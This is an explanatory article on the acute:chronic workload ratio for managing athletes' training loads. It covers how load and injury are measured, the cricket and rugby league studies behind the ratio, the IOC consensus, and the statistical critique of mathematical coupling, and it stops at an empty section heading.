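# Proxy Metrics in Automated Athletic Coaching: The Workload Ratio Controversy

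## Training load, injury and automated coaches

Coaches and fitness software use the acute:chronic workload ratio (ACWR) to judge whether an athlete has increased training too quickly. The ratio is the athlete's training over the latest week divided by the weekly average over the last three or four weeks. Its promoters presented it as a guide to injury risk, but statisticians and sports scientists have since argued that much of its apparent link with injury comes from the arithmetic and has little to do with muscle or bone. Meanwhile, developers have built the ratio into the training targets of consumer devices and into data for training and testing AI coaches.

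### Training load

Training load is a number for how much training an athlete did. Sports scientists split it into external and internal load. External load is the work itself, such as kilometres run, speed, jumps or weight lifted. Much of the data on it now comes from wearable satellite receivers and from accelerometers, which register changes in motion. *Wearable sensors for monitoring the internal and external workload of the athlete* (Seshadri, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that the satellite receivers can locate a player to within a metre. Internal load is the athlete's response to the work, such as a raised heart rate or a sense of effort. An 8 km run in 40 minutes is the same external load for a club runner and a beginner, but the beginner's heart will beat much faster. *Understanding Training Load as Exposure and Dose* (Impellizzeri, Shrier and colleagues, 2023) compares the split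 to pharmacology, where the amount of a drug that reaches a person differs from the amount the body absorbs. The body adapts to the internal load, which a coach can usually change only by changing the external load.

The cheapest measure of internal load is session-RPE, short for session rating of perceived exertion. After training, the athlete answers the question "How was your workout?" on a scale from 0 (rest) to 10 (maximal), where 3 means moderate and 5 means hard. The coach multiplies the answer by the length of the session in minutes. Haddad, Stylianides and colleagues (2017), in *Session-RPE Method for Training Load Monitoring*, give the example of an 87-minute session with a rating of 4:

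87 × 4 = 348 arbitrary units

A 35-minute session rated 10 would score 350, almost the same as a longer, easier session. The wording of the question also matters. In *The Validity of the Session Rating of Perceived Exertion Method*, a study of professional ballet dancers, the investigator asked about the "intensity" of each rehearsal because an athlete answering the original question may already be taking the session's length into account. Multiplying the rating by the number of minutes would then count duration twice.

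TRIMP, short for training impulse, replaces the athlete's opinion with heart rate. The physiologist Eric Banister and colleagues devised it. The calculation starts from the fraction of the athlete's heart-rate reserve in use, meaning how far the heart rate has climbed from its resting value towards its maximum:

h = (exercise heart rate − resting heart rate) ÷ (maximum heart rate − resting heart rate)

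TRIMP for men = minutes × h × 0.64e^(1.92h)

TRIMP for women = minutes × h × 0.86e^(1.67h)

The exponential term follows the rise in blood lactate as exercise gets harder. For a man with a resting heart rate of 50 and a maximum of 190, a 40-minute run at 155 beats per minute gives an h of 105 ÷ 140 = 0.75, an exponential term of about 2.70, and a TRIMP of 40 × 0.75 × 2.70 = 81. An hour's jog at 120 beats per minute gives an h of 0.5, a term of about 1.67, and a TRIMP of 50. Without the exponential term, both sessions would score 30. Kontro, Mastracci and colleagues (2026) explain in *The three-dimensional impulse-response model* that Banister's weighting keeps long, gentle exercise from counting for too much. They also note that heart rate is an imperfect measure because it lags behind changes in effort, drifts during long sessions, and responds to the weather and to nerves.

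Session-RPE and TRIMP often rise and fall together. In the soccer studies that Haddad and colleagues collected, most correlations between session-RPE and heart-rate scores lie between 0.5 and 0.9, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But in one study of interval training in taekwondo, the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.20. In *Do Training Load Metrics Agree?* (2026), Scheltinga, Buurke and colleagues calculated session-RPE, TRIMP and a mechanical score for twelve experienced runners, who each did an easy endurance run, a fast 5 km and a set of five 1 km intervals. The mechanical score came from motion sensors that estimate the force of each footfall.

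| Session | Session-RPE | TRIMP | Mechanical score (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance run | 112 | 85 | 21.3 |
| Fast 5 km | 194 | 94 | 23.9 |
| Intervals | 188 | 95 | 24.2 |

The fast 5 km scored 73% higher than the endurance run on session-RPE but only 10% higher on TRIMP, and the 10% difference could be due to chance in a group this small. Only session-RPE and TRIMP correlated significantly, at 0.49. Every runner did the endurance run first, and the sensors ran out of memory before it ended, which shortened its scored time from 45 minutes to about 38. Including the missing minutes would raise its session-RPE to about 130, still far below the other two sessions. A coach comparing one week's load with the last can therefore get quite different results from the same runs, depending on the measure. Rebelo, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Training Effects in Athletes*, conclude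 that there is no universally accepted gold standard for measuring external or internal load. Heart rate, for instance, works well for steady aerobic exercise but poorly for sprints and weights.

### What counts as an injury

Some tissue damage is an ordinary part of training, and the repair can leave muscle and bone stronger. Kalkhoven, Impellizzeri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-Accuracy Athletic Injury Predictions Using a First-Principles Modelling Approach*, therefore place the start of an injury at a threshold. They write damage to a tissue as a number D, from 0 (intact) to 1 (complete failure), and say that an injury occurs when D passes a critical value. Damage also lowers the load that the tissue can bear:

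remaining strength = original strength × (1 − D)

A tendon with D = 0.3 keeps 70% of its strength, so a sprint it withstood in March may tear it in May. Rest and repair lower D.

A single identifiable event causes a traumatic injury, such as a leg broken in a bad tackle. An overuse injury, such as a stress fracture of the shin, has no such event, and it is hard to record because the athlete often cannot say which day it began.

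*An update of the Japanese Oslo Sports Trauma Research Center questionnaires* lays out three definitions of a recordable injury that researchers use. The broadest counts any physical complaint. A narrower one counts only complaints for which the athlete sought medical attention. The narrowest, and the traditional choice, is time loss, which counts only injuries that kept the athlete from completing a session or match or from taking part in a later one. *Japanese translation and validation of web-based questionnaires on overuse injuries* points out that time-loss records undercount overuse injuries in particular, because athletes with sore tendons often keep training.

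The share of injuries attributed to overuse can depend on how a study defines injury. *Japanese translation and modification of the Oslo Sports Trauma Research Centre* cites a study of college athletes that counted only time-loss injuries. Among female swimmers, that study found 9.7 overuse injuries and 8.5 acute ones per 10,000 exposures (an exposure is one athlete in one session), so overuse made up about 53% of the total. Another study of swimmers counted every injury that received medical attention and put the share at 63.7%. The two studies covered different swimmers, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

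Bahr, Clarsen and colleagues (2020) tried to standardize the recording of injury and illness in *International Olympic Committee consensus statement*, which defines a health problem as any loss of normal full health, whether or not the athlete stopped training or saw a doctor. In *Incidence, Prevalence, and Burden of Health Problems in Elite Female Ice Hockey*, players answered four questions about their participation, training volume, performance and pain over the past week, and any answer short of "no problem" counted. Researchers who follow the same statement can still count far fewer problems. *Monitoring of internal load, sleep, and well-being*, a study of professional basketball players, included only problems that caused a player to miss at least one session or match, so a player who trained all season with a painful Achilles tendon would be a case in the hockey data but not in the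 basketball data. For adolescents, *Methods of Monitoring Internal and External Loads* found definitions ranging from a physical complaint to an absence of more than three weeks, and identified this inconsistency as one obstacle to consensus on load and injury.

Load is also only one of many causes of injury. In Kalkhoven and colleagues' scheme, sleep, nutrition and coordination all affect injury by changing either the force on a tissue or the tissue's strength. Temm, Standing and Best (2022), in *Training, Wellbeing and Recovery Load Monitoring in Female Youth Athletes*, report that in a cohort of 136 girls in sport, those with low bone mineral density were more than three times as likely to get injured, and those with infrequent or absent periods had almost three times the risk of those with regular ones. Two girls in that cohort could therefore have identical training logs but very different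 injury risks.

### Proxies and target outcomes

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the outcome that matters, called the target. Suppose a cycling coach wants a rider to do better in road races. Races are few, and tactics and weather affect the results, so the coach sets a monthly time trial on a stationary bicycle and adjusts the training to improve the time. The time trial is a proxy for road racing, and it works as long as the changes that improve the rider's time also improve their racing. If the rider starts to skip group rides to save energy for the test, their times may improve while their skill at riding in a pack declines.

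Impellizzeri and colleagues call the extreme form of proxy failure the surrogate paradox, in which an intervention improves the proxy but harms the target because it also affects the target in ways that bypass the proxy. A good proxy needs evidence that changing it also changes the target. They write that people in sport commonly assume this link without testing it.

Training load is itself a proxy. Bones and tendons are injured by the forces inside them, which kilometres, heartbeats and ratings of effort do not measure. Researchers sometimes acknowledge this. *‘In search of lost time’*, a study of professional tennis, uses the number of games played as a stand-in for mechanical stress and warns that players with equal counts may have undergone quite different strain. Even a sensor that perfectly estimated the force between a runner's foot and the ground would not capture the total force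 inside the bones, because much of it comes from the runner's own muscles pulling on them. Scheltinga and colleagues say that no method yet estimates internal forces reliably outdoors.

The mismatch between distance and damage can be large, because damage may grow much faster than force. The study's mechanical score raises the peak force of every step to the ninth power, so a step that lands 10% harder counts 2.4 times as much (1.1 to the ninth power), while a tally of kilometres counts the two steps the same. The exponent comes from laboratory tests on Achilles tendon and may not apply to a whole runner, but any exponent well above 1 makes distance a rough guide to damage.

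The workload ratio divides one training load by another, and each load is itself a proxy for the stress on a particular tissue. Injury also depends on how much damage builds up in that tissue and how strong it is at the time. If a runner's watch always overstates distance by 5%, the error cancels in the division. Errors that vary from week to week remain, such as those caused by a move from flat roads to steep descents or by a week of bad sleep.

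### Kinds of training recommender

A training recommender is software that chooses or adjusts an athlete's training. Some recommenders follow fixed rules that a person wrote. One example is the 10% rule, which holds that weekly training should not change by more than 10% from one week to the next. The software uses the distance in the athlete's log to set a limit for the coming week, such as 44 km after a week of 40 km. Anyone can check the calculation, and two athletes with the same log get the same limit, whatever their age or history of stress fractures.

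Learned models get their rules from past data. A developer supplies many athlete records, each containing inputs such as recent loads, age and previous injuries, and a label for whether an injury followed. The algorithm finds a pattern that links inputs to labels and uses it to predict a category or probability for a new athlete. *Machine Learning for Understanding and Predicting Injuries in Football* (Majumdar, Bakirov and colleagues, 2022) reviews such models. In one study, researchers followed 26 players for 23 weeks, in which 21 non-contact injuries occurred, and trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. It detected 80% of the injuries, and half of its alarms were false.

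A model trained to predict injury or load can be no better than the label it learns from. *Explainable temporal deep learning for athlete-independent classification of injury-labeled days* describes a model that reads seven days of a distance runner's training and classifies the day as injured or not. The labels in its source data do not include diagnosis, body part or severity. *Physiological load estimation in athletes using ECG-derived features and gradient-boosted modeling* describes a model that predicts training impulse (TRIMP), which is itself a proxy. Neither model recommends anything on its own. A developer must add a rule, such as shortening the next day's run when the predicted risk passes a threshold.

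Developers train language models on a very large body of writing to predict how a passage continues, then train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. As a coach, a language model responds to the athlete's own words, and perhaps a training log or watch data, with a weekly plan, an explanation or a reply to a complaint about a sore shin. It can take account of things that no fixed rule covers, such as a work trip or a fear of hills. It can also repeat a rule of thumb from its training text with no check on whether the rule is sound, and it may give a different plan when asked the same question on another day. A product can combine the two approaches by calculating a weekly target with a fixed rule and using a language model to explain it.

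### Three statistics

Studies of load and injury rely on three statistics. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of injury change when a predictor rises by one unit. If the odds are 1 to 9 (a 10% chance), an odds ratio of 2 makes them 2 to 9 (about 18%). A hazard ratio compares the rates at which still-uninjured athletes in two groups get injured. If 2 in 100 of these runners get hurt each week in one group and 3 in 100 in the other, the hazard ratio is about 1.5. The c-statistic is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen injured case above an uninjured one. A model with a c-statistic of 0.7 ranks 70 in 100 such pairs correctly, and one with 0.5 does no better than chance.

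Machine-learning papers usually call the c-statistic the area under the curve, or AUC. The football models in Majumdar and colleagues' review have AUCs from 0.66 to 0.97, but the reviewers warn that the measure can mislead when injuries are rare. For example, if 10 of 1,000 player-days end in injury, a model that flags 80% of the injury days and clears 80% of the others would typically have an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9, but 198 of its 206 alarms would fall on days without an injury.

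## The acute:chronic workload ratio and the case for it

### Calculating the ratio

In the formula for the ratio, the latest week's training is the acute load and the weekly average is the chronic load:

workload ratio = acute load ÷ chronic load

Take a runner who covers 40, 40, 40 and then 60 km in four consecutive weeks. The acute load is 60 km. If the chronic load is the average of all four weeks, it is 45 km and the ratio is 60 ÷ 45 = 1.33. Sports scientists call this the coupled ratio, because the 60 km week appears on both sides of the division, an overlap that critics say distorts the results. If the chronic load is the average of the three earlier weeks only, it is 40 km and the uncoupled ratio is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. The founding studies used the coupled version. With a four-week window, a simple formula converts one into the other:

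coupled ratio = 4 × uncoupled ratio ÷ (uncoupled ratio + 3)

A coupled ratio of 1.5, which proponents treat as a warning sign, means the athlete did 80% more work in the latest week than in an average week of the previous three.

The ratio also depends on the length of the chronic window. Suppose a runner covers 20, 30, 40 and 50 km in successive weeks. The coupled ratio for the last week is 1.43 with a four-week window, 1.25 with three weeks and 1.11 with two. Software that warned users whenever the ratio passed 1.3 would warn this runner only if it used the four-week window. Proponents have recommended three to six weeks. Critics reply that nobody has given a reason for any particular length, according to the editorial *Acute: Chronic Workload Ratio* (Zouhal, Boullosa and colleagues, 2021).

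The simplest chronic load is a rolling average, in which a run from 27 days ago counts as much as yesterday's. An exponentially weighted average gives recent days more weight. The software updates it every day:

today's average = λ × today's load + (1 − λ) × yesterday's average

Here λ is 2 ÷ (N + 1) for a window of N days, so it is 0.25 for seven days and about 0.07 for 28. Suppose a runner has run 6 km every day for months, runs 20 km one day, and then goes back to 6 km a day. With rolling averages, the coupled ratio jumps to 1.23, stays there for seven days, and falls to 0.92 when the 20 km run drops out of the acute window. With exponential weighting, it reaches 1.36 on the day of the 20 km run and is back to about 1.0 six days later. In a study of under-18 soccer players that Zouhal and colleagues summarize, the exponentially weighted ratio correlated more strongly with injury.

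### From subtraction to division

The idea behind the ratio comes from a model of performance that Eric Banister, who devised TRIMP, published with colleagues in 1975. In the model, every session has two effects. It adds to fitness, which fades slowly, and it adds to fatigue, which is larger at first but fades quickly:

performance = baseline + fitness − fatigue

In one common version, a session with a load of 100 adds 100 points of fitness and 200 of fatigue. Fitness takes 45 days to fall to 37% of its starting value, and fatigue takes 15. The session therefore lowers predicted performance for about 16 days and raises it afterwards. On day 30, about 51 points of fitness and 27 of fatigue remain. Coaches use the same reasoning when they cut an athlete's training before a big race.

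Sports scientists later simplified the model by using the latest week's load as a stand-in for fatigue and the average load of the last few weeks as a stand-in for fitness. Tim Gabbett, an Australian sports scientist and consultant to professional teams, and his colleagues then divided fatigue by fitness instead of subtracting it from fitness, as Banister had. They used the result to study injury, which Banister's model did not cover. Division can give very different athletes the same ratio. A runner who goes from 20 to 30 km a week and one who goes from 80 to 120 km both have an uncoupled ratio of 1.5, but the first has added 10 km and the second 40.

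The researchers first called their ratio the "training-stress balance", a name endurance coaches use for the difference between chronic and acute load. In a Training Ground Guru interview, *Tim Gabbett's guide to acute-chronic load*, Gabbett said that many players and coaches could not understand the terminology, so his group began calling it the acute:chronic workload ratio instead.

### The cricket and rugby league studies

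Billy Hulin, Gabbett and colleagues published the first study of the ratio and injury in 2014. They followed 28 cricket fast bowlers for a total of 43 seasons and measured load as balls bowled and as session-RPE. After a week with a ratio of 0.99 or below, a bowler had about a 4% chance of injury in the next seven days. After a week with a ratio of 1.5 or more, the risk was two to four times as high.

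It is hard to tell whether such findings have helped cricket as a whole. *Quantification of the demands of cricket bowling* (Constable, Wundersitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that fast bowlers' injury rates have not fallen in recent years, although teams have adopted various ways of monitoring workload. Simple counts of bowling, which include no chronic load, also reflect some of the risk. *Quantifying Workload and Injury Risk Among Cricket Fast Bowlers* gives a relative risk of 1.54 for injury in the month after a bowler delivers more than 50 overs (300 balls) within five days.

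The largest of the founding studies came from rugby league. Hulin, Gabbett and colleagues (2016), in *The acute:chronic workload ratio predicts injury*, tracked 53 players at one elite Australian club over two seasons. Satellite receivers recorded the distance that each player ran in every field session and match. The club's senior physiotherapist logged 205 time-loss injuries. The researchers sorted player-weeks into bands by their ratio and calculated the share of each band that ended in injury, either in the same week or in the following one:

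| Workload ratio | Injured in the same week | Injured in the following week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or less | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.31–0.66 | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| 0.67–1.02 | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| 1.03–1.38 | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| 1.39–1.74 | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| 1.75–2.10 | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| 2.11 or more | 16.7% | 11.8% |

The players with the highest ratios had the highest risk, but there were very few of them. The 16.7%, with its 90% margin of error of plus or minus 14.4 points, matches three injuries in 18 player-weeks, and the 11.8% matches two in 17. Hulin and colleagues estimated that the top band carried twice the same-week risk of the band just below it, with a 90% interval from about 0.1 to 34 times. They still rated the difference "likely", because their method gave that label to any effect with at least a 75% probability of being real.

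Risk barely changes across the middle of the table. It was lowest for the players with the lowest ratios, presumably because they had hardly trained or played. The researchers had removed the 86 of 2,292 player-weeks with very low chronic loads, because at those loads even a harmless increase, such as from 1 km a week to 3 km, produces a very high ratio.

Hulin and colleagues concluded that the ratio predicted injury better than acute or chronic load did alone. Their case against chronic load is reasonable, since injury risk hardly changed across its range. The case against acute load is weaker, because 18.8% of players got injured in the heaviest weeks (28.8 km or more), slightly more than in the band with the highest ratios. The ratio was better at predicting injuries in the following week, but that result rests on a difference between two injuries and none.

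Their most influential finding concerned players used to a lot of running. The researchers split the data at the median chronic load, about 16 km a week, and averaged the ratio over two weeks. When the ratio was a little above 1, injury risk was 6.2% for players with a high chronic load and 9.3% for those with a low one. High-load players lost this advantage when their workload spiked, with a risk of 28.6% once the ratio reached 1.54, compared with 18.2% for low-load players at ratios of 2.17 or more. *Low chronic workload and the acute:chronic workload ratio* (2016), a second study at this level of the sport, followed 28 players for two seasons and found that short gaps between matches mattered less for injury than the ratio and a low chronic load did.

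### How the sweet spot curve was drawn

The best-known picture of the ratio is a U-shaped curve of injury risk, with a green band at the bottom and a red band on the right. Peter Blanch, who had worked for Cricket Australia, and Gabbett drew the underlying curve for a paper on when injured athletes should return to play. They used results from cricket, rugby league and Australian football. Each point represented one band of ratios in one set of results. They plotted each band at its midpoint, such as 0.75 for the band from 0.5 to 1.0, and open-ended bands at their boundaries, such as 2.0 for everything above 2.0. They left out the rugby league results for players with very high training loads, reasoning that a player coming back from injury would not have one. They then fitted a parabola (a second-order polynomial) to the points.

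The curve accounted for 53% of the variation in injury risk, against 34% for a straight line. The 53% measures how closely the curve fits the averages of the bands. Averaging hides most of the difference between athletes, so the figure does not measure how well the ratio can predict which player will get hurt. The choice of equation also affects the curve's shape. A parabola rises on both sides of its lowest point, so the fitted curve turns upward at low ratios, even though the rugby league players with the lowest ratios were the safest in the study. Blanch and Gabbett described the curve as illustrative and wrote that each sport would probably need its own model.

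They also showed how a team might use it. A fast bowler can expect to bowl about 240 balls in a four- or five-day match. If he has averaged 120 balls a week during his recovery, his ratio will be 2.0 and his risk of injury in the following week about 12%, three times the usual 4%. If he has built up to 180 balls a week, his ratio will be 1.33 and his risk about 5%. The example seems to mix two versions of the ratio. If the 120 balls describe the weeks before the match, 2.0 is an uncoupled ratio, while the studies behind the curve used coupled ones. The coupled ratio would be 1.6, because including the match week raises the average to 150 balls.

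In a second example, a soccer or rugby player has missed three matches with a hamstring injury. If he returns in week 8, his risk is 11–15%. If he trains at 80% of his normal load that week and plays in week 9, it falls to 5–8%.

Gabbett introduced the colours in his 2016 review of training and injury. He called ratios from 0.8 to 1.3 the "sweet spot" and ratios of 1.5 or more the "danger zone", and advised practitioners to keep athletes in the sweet spot. Zouhal and colleagues describe a later test in elite soccer players and pentathletes, in which the researchers found that injuries were associated with the ratio in general but found no evidence of a lower risk between 0.8 and 1.3.

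### The training-injury prevention paradox

Gabbett's review also set out the argument that made the ratio popular. Gabbett argued that athletes who are used to high loads get injured less often than athletes who train lightly, which he called the training-injury prevention paradox. Many people in sport had believed that more training meant more injuries and that the safe response was to train less.

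Gabbett starts from the claim that training prepares the body. Across many sports, athletes with better endurance, strength and speed get injured less often, and they develop those qualities by training hard. He cited evidence that players who had trained for more than 18 weeks before their first injury were less likely to suffer another one. He also pointed to cricket, where fast bowlers who delivered between 123 and 188 balls a week had the lowest risk. Those who bowled more or less than that had about 1.4 times the risk.

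The next step in the argument is that athletes get injured when they take on load they are not prepared for. Blanch and Gabbett described a rugby league player recovering from a hamstring strain who ran about 30 m at high speed in a half-hour session. A week later he ran about 750 m at high speed and strained the hamstring again. On this view, the 750 m was dangerous because he had been running only 30 m. Too little training can also leave athletes unprepared. Gabbett reported that rugby league players who ran more than 9 m per session at very high speed were 2.7 times as likely to suffer a soft-tissue injury. A cautious coach might respond by cutting out the sprints, but then the players would have to sprint flat out in a match without having practised it.

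The ratio measures this gap by comparing the acute load, which represents what the athlete has just done, with the chronic load, which represents what the athlete has prepared for. Gabbett concluded that coaches should raise training loads gradually and keep them high, and that cutting training is often the wrong way to prevent injury. In some of his own rugby league data, the risk of injury rose steeply with weekly load and then levelled off. He also suggested that players might become more resilient if coaches could use the ratio to guide them safely through the steep part of the curve.

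The workload ratio could appeal to both coaches and medical staff. Gabbett and Whiteley (2016), in *Two Training-Load Paradoxes*, observed that in professional clubs the fitness staff tend to want much more training and the medical staff much less, and that the two often work in relative isolation. A single number that both could watch offered a way to settle the dispute.

Each step in the argument can fail separately. Training may well prepare the body, and abrupt increases may well injure people, even if dividing one week's load by a month's average is a poor way to detect those increases. The evidence that high loads protect players is also hard to interpret, because healthy players are able to train more. *Training Load, Mileage, and Perceived Exertion as a Predictive Model of Injury*, a recent study of women's soccer, found that higher training load was associated with lower odds of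 a more severe injury or illness (odds ratio 0.58), which the researchers explained by citing the paradox. In the same data, players who covered more distance had a higher risk of injury.

### The Olympic consensus

The ratio gained official support in August 2016. An expert group convened by the International Olympic Committee (IOC) had met the previous November and reviewed 104 publications on load and injury. Its consensus statement, *How much is too much?* (Soligard, Schwellnus et al., 2016), reports that an athlete's likelihood of injury is below 10% when the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.3, and more than doubles when it exceeds 1.5. Gabbett was one of the 18 authors. The supporting data came from Australian football, cricket and rugby league, the same three sports as the Blanch and Gabbett curve, so the consensus gave that evidence the IOC's authority without a new test.

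The experts advised athletes to limit weekly increases in load to less than 10%, or to keep the ratio between 0.8 and 1.3. These are very different limits. After three weeks of 40 km, a coupled ratio of 1.3 allows a runner almost 58 km, an increase of 44%. Yet in unpublished data that Gabbett himself described in his 2016 review, players whose weekly load rose by 15% or more had an injury risk of between 21% and 49%. A runner who increased load by 10% every week would have a steady ratio of about 1.15, well inside the sweet spot.

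Soligard and colleagues cautioned that data from a few sports made it hard to give guidelines for others, and that no single marker had been shown to identify an athlete who is responding badly to training. They advised coaches to prescribe load individually. They also wrote that people generally believed the same principles would hold in individual endurance sports, pending confirmation. In 2021 Zouhal and colleagues, citing an article in their collection, reported that no study in an individual sport had yet proved the ratio valid. This gap matters for a runner whose watch gives advice based on results from team sports.

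The IOC did not revise its advice on load in its 2020 consensus statement on recording injury and illness. Zouhal and colleagues still cited the IOC's 2016 statement as a recommendation of the ratio.

Later papers repeated the numbers without most of the caveats. In their 2019 review of wearable sensors, Seshadri and colleagues reproduced the coloured curve and told athletes to aim for a ratio of about 0.8 to 1.3. *Predicting Injuries in Football Based on Data Collected from GPS-Based Wearable Sensors* (Piłka, Grzelak and colleagues, 2023) turned the range into a scoring rule for a professional Polish club. A ratio from 0.8 to 1.3 scores 0, a ratio just outside it scores 3, and one above 1.6 or below 0.5 scores the maximum of 10. The software averages this score with five others to decide whether to flag a player. Piłka and colleagues also reported the main finding of the rugby league study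 backwards, writing that players with a high chronic load are more vulnerable at moderate ratios and less vulnerable in a spike.

### What the proponents say now

In a 2018 clarification, Hulin and Gabbett regretted using the words "predict" and "predictive" in their titles, because readers had taken them to mean that the ratio could forecast an injury with some certainty. They wrote that they had shown associations between workload and injury, which a coach could use along with other information to judge when the risk was higher or lower. They added that a ratio of 1.5 was not a magical boundary at which all training should stop, and that anyone using the ratio should also consider the size of the chronic load.

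By Blanch and Gabbett's figures, a bowler with a ratio of 2.0 has three times the usual risk, yet 88 of every 100 such bowlers will not be injured in the following week. Hulin and Gabbett also said that they had used more appropriate language in the papers themselves, which is only partly true. In the body of the 2016 rugby league paper, Hulin and colleagues wrote that the ratio "predicted injury" and called it a better predictor than acute or chronic load alone. In a review the same year, Gabbett called the ratio a best-practice predictor of training-related injuries.

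Critics had pointed to athletes who got injured at ordinary ratios and others who tolerated very high ones. Gabbett's answer, as *A new conceptual framework for managing hamstring injury risk in soccer* presents it, is that other characteristics moderate the relationship, meaning that they raise or lower an athlete's risk at a given workload. Poor aerobic fitness, a lack of strength or speed, and a low chronic load all make a spike in workload more dangerous. This is plausible, and it fits the view that injury occurs when the force on a tissue exceeds its strength. It also makes the ratio harder to test, because a researcher can attribute almost any exception to a moderator afterwards. For a fair test, researchers would have to specify in advance what the moderators are and how much each one shifts the risk.

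By 2020 Gabbett was putting more weight on gradual progression. *How Much?* (Gabbett, 2020) describes training as a climb from an athlete's current capacity to a "ceiling", the capacity the sport demands. The climb takes time, and physical capacities adapt at different rates. A runner's heart and lungs may be ready for a longer run weeks before the shins are, but the ratio for weekly distance is the same for both.

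## Mathematical coupling

The overlap in the coupled ratio makes the acute and chronic loads look related even when they are not. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling.

### Coupling, confounding and real correlation

In *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, Tu (2016) defines mathematical coupling as occurring when one variable directly or indirectly contains all or part of another and the two are analysed with correlation or regression.

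Research on energy use has a similar problem. Scientists often calculate a person's activity expenditure by subtracting resting expenditure from total expenditure, and then correlate the result with resting expenditure. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity* describes a simulation of 100 people whose resting and total expenditure were random and had a correlation of only 0.02. Activity and resting expenditure were still negatively correlated, because the higher a person's resting expenditure, the more was subtracted from their total.

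Coupling differs from confounding, in which a third factor affects both quantities. An old hamstring injury may lead a player to train less and also make a new injury more likely, so light training would look dangerous. A researcher who knows about the old injury can adjust for it. Coupling involves no third factor, and the remedy is to change the calculation.

Training loads in different weeks can also be correlated even without the overlap. A player who ran a lot last month will probably run a lot this week, because the coach, the position and the time of season are the same.

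Tu argues that zero, the usual benchmark for testing a correlation, is the wrong one for coupled variables. Tu's example uses data on 47 gum lesions treated by surgery. The initial depth of the gum pocket had a correlation of 0.354 with the percentage by which it shrank. Compared with zero, this suggests that deeper pockets improved by a greater percentage. But coupling alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.63 in these data. The observed correlation was significantly lower, so deeper pockets had improved by a smaller percentage.

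### Why the overlap produces a correlation of 0.5

The benchmark for the workload ratio takes only a few lines to derive. Call the latest week's load A and the three earlier weeks W1, W2 and W3. Suppose that the four loads are independent of one another and that each has the same standard deviation, s. The coupled chronic load is

C = (A + W1 + W2 + W3) ÷ 4

A is unrelated to the other three weeks, so it covaries with C only through its own quarter share:

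covariance of A and C = s² ÷ 4

variance of C = 4s² ÷ 16 = s² ÷ 4, so the standard deviation of C = s ÷ 2

correlation of A and C = (s² ÷ 4) ÷ (s × s ÷ 2) = 0.5

With a chronic window of n weeks, the correlation between A and the chronic load is 1 ÷ √n, which is 0.58 for three weeks and 0.41 for six. The correlation between A and the average of the other three weeks is 0, because they have no weeks in common.

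Lolli, Batterham and colleagues tested this with simulated data in *Mathematical coupling causes spurious correlation within the conventional acute-to-chronic workload ratio calculations* (2017). They took the average and spread of weekly high-speed running from a study of elite Australian footballers and generated four weeks of distances for 1,000 imaginary players. The weekly averages were all close to 2,000 m, with standard deviations of 860 to 901 m. They generated each week independently, so a player's distance in one week did not predict his distance in the next.

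The acute load and the coupled chronic load had a correlation of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.56). The formula predicts 0.51 when adjusted for the slightly unequal spreads. Leaving the latest week out of the chronic load reduced the correlation to 0.01 (interval −0.05 to 0.07).

Lolli and colleagues also objected that coupling artificially shrinks the differences between players. The standard deviation of chronic load was 439 m with the latest week included and 499 m without it. This objection is weaker, because averaging four independent weeks instead of three multiplies the standard deviation by √3 ÷ 2, or 0.87, and 439 ÷ 499 is 0.88. Averaging four earlier weeks, with no overlap, would have shrunk the differences by about as much.

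### Converting one ratio into the other

The link between the two versions of the ratio is also simple. If P is the average of the three earlier weeks, the uncoupled ratio is A ÷ P. The coupled chronic load is (A + 3P) ÷ 4, so

coupled ratio = 4A ÷ (A + 3P)

Dividing the top and bottom by P gives the conversion formula from the previous section, and rearranging it gives the reverse:

uncoupled = 3 × coupled ÷ (4 − coupled)

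The coupled ratio is also four times the latest week's share of the month's training, so at a ratio of 1, the athlete did a quarter of the month's work in the latest week. The table shows what other values mean for an athlete who averaged 10 units of load a week over the previous three weeks.

| Coupled ratio | Uncoupled ratio | Latest week's load | Share of the four weeks' load |
|---|---|---|---|
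| 0.8 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 | 1.44 | 14.4 | 32.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.80 | 18.0 | 37.5% |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | 30.0 | 50% |
| 3.0 | 9.00 | 90.0 | 75% |

The coupled and uncoupled ratios are equal at 1 and diverge on either side, with the gap growing quickly at high values. The highest band in the founding rugby league study began at a coupled ratio of 2.11. To reach it, a player had to run more than three times as far in one week as his average for the previous three, which helps explain why so few player-weeks fell in that band.

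The latest week's share of the four-week load cannot exceed 100%, so the coupled ratio cannot exceed 4. Wang, Trejo Vargas and colleagues (2019), in *The acute:chronic workload ratio*, show this with an athlete who trains after three weeks of doing nothing. The chronic load is then a quarter of the latest week's load, so the ratio is 4 whether the athlete jogs 2 km that week or runs 60 km. Wang and colleagues conclude that the coupled ratio is unlikely to predict injury well when the acute load is relatively high.

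The highest possible ratio is lower still when the software has less than four weeks of data. *Acute:Chronic Workload Ratios?* (2018), a tutorial on calculating the ratio in the programming language R, includes data from the first ten days of a college athlete's season. In the first week, the athlete's daily load ranged from 0 to 1,264 units, but the ratio was 1.00 every day because the code averages whatever days are available, so the acute and chronic windows held the same days. After the first week, the highest ratio such code can return on day d is d ÷ 7. A new user therefore could not reach a warning threshold of 1.5 before the eleventh day, however hard they trained.

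Exponential weighting does not remove the overlap. Wang and colleagues point out that both weighted averages draw on the same 28 days, so the latest sessions still count in both. With the usual settings of 7 and 28 days, the ratio cannot exceed 29 ÷ 8, or about 3.6. The R tutorial applies the conversion formula to exponentially weighted ratios, but the results are only approximate because the formula assumes that the latest week has exactly a quarter of the weight in the chronic load. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating a weighted acute load from the last 7 days and a weighted chronic load from the 28 days before those.

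### Effects on thresholds, effect sizes and injury risk

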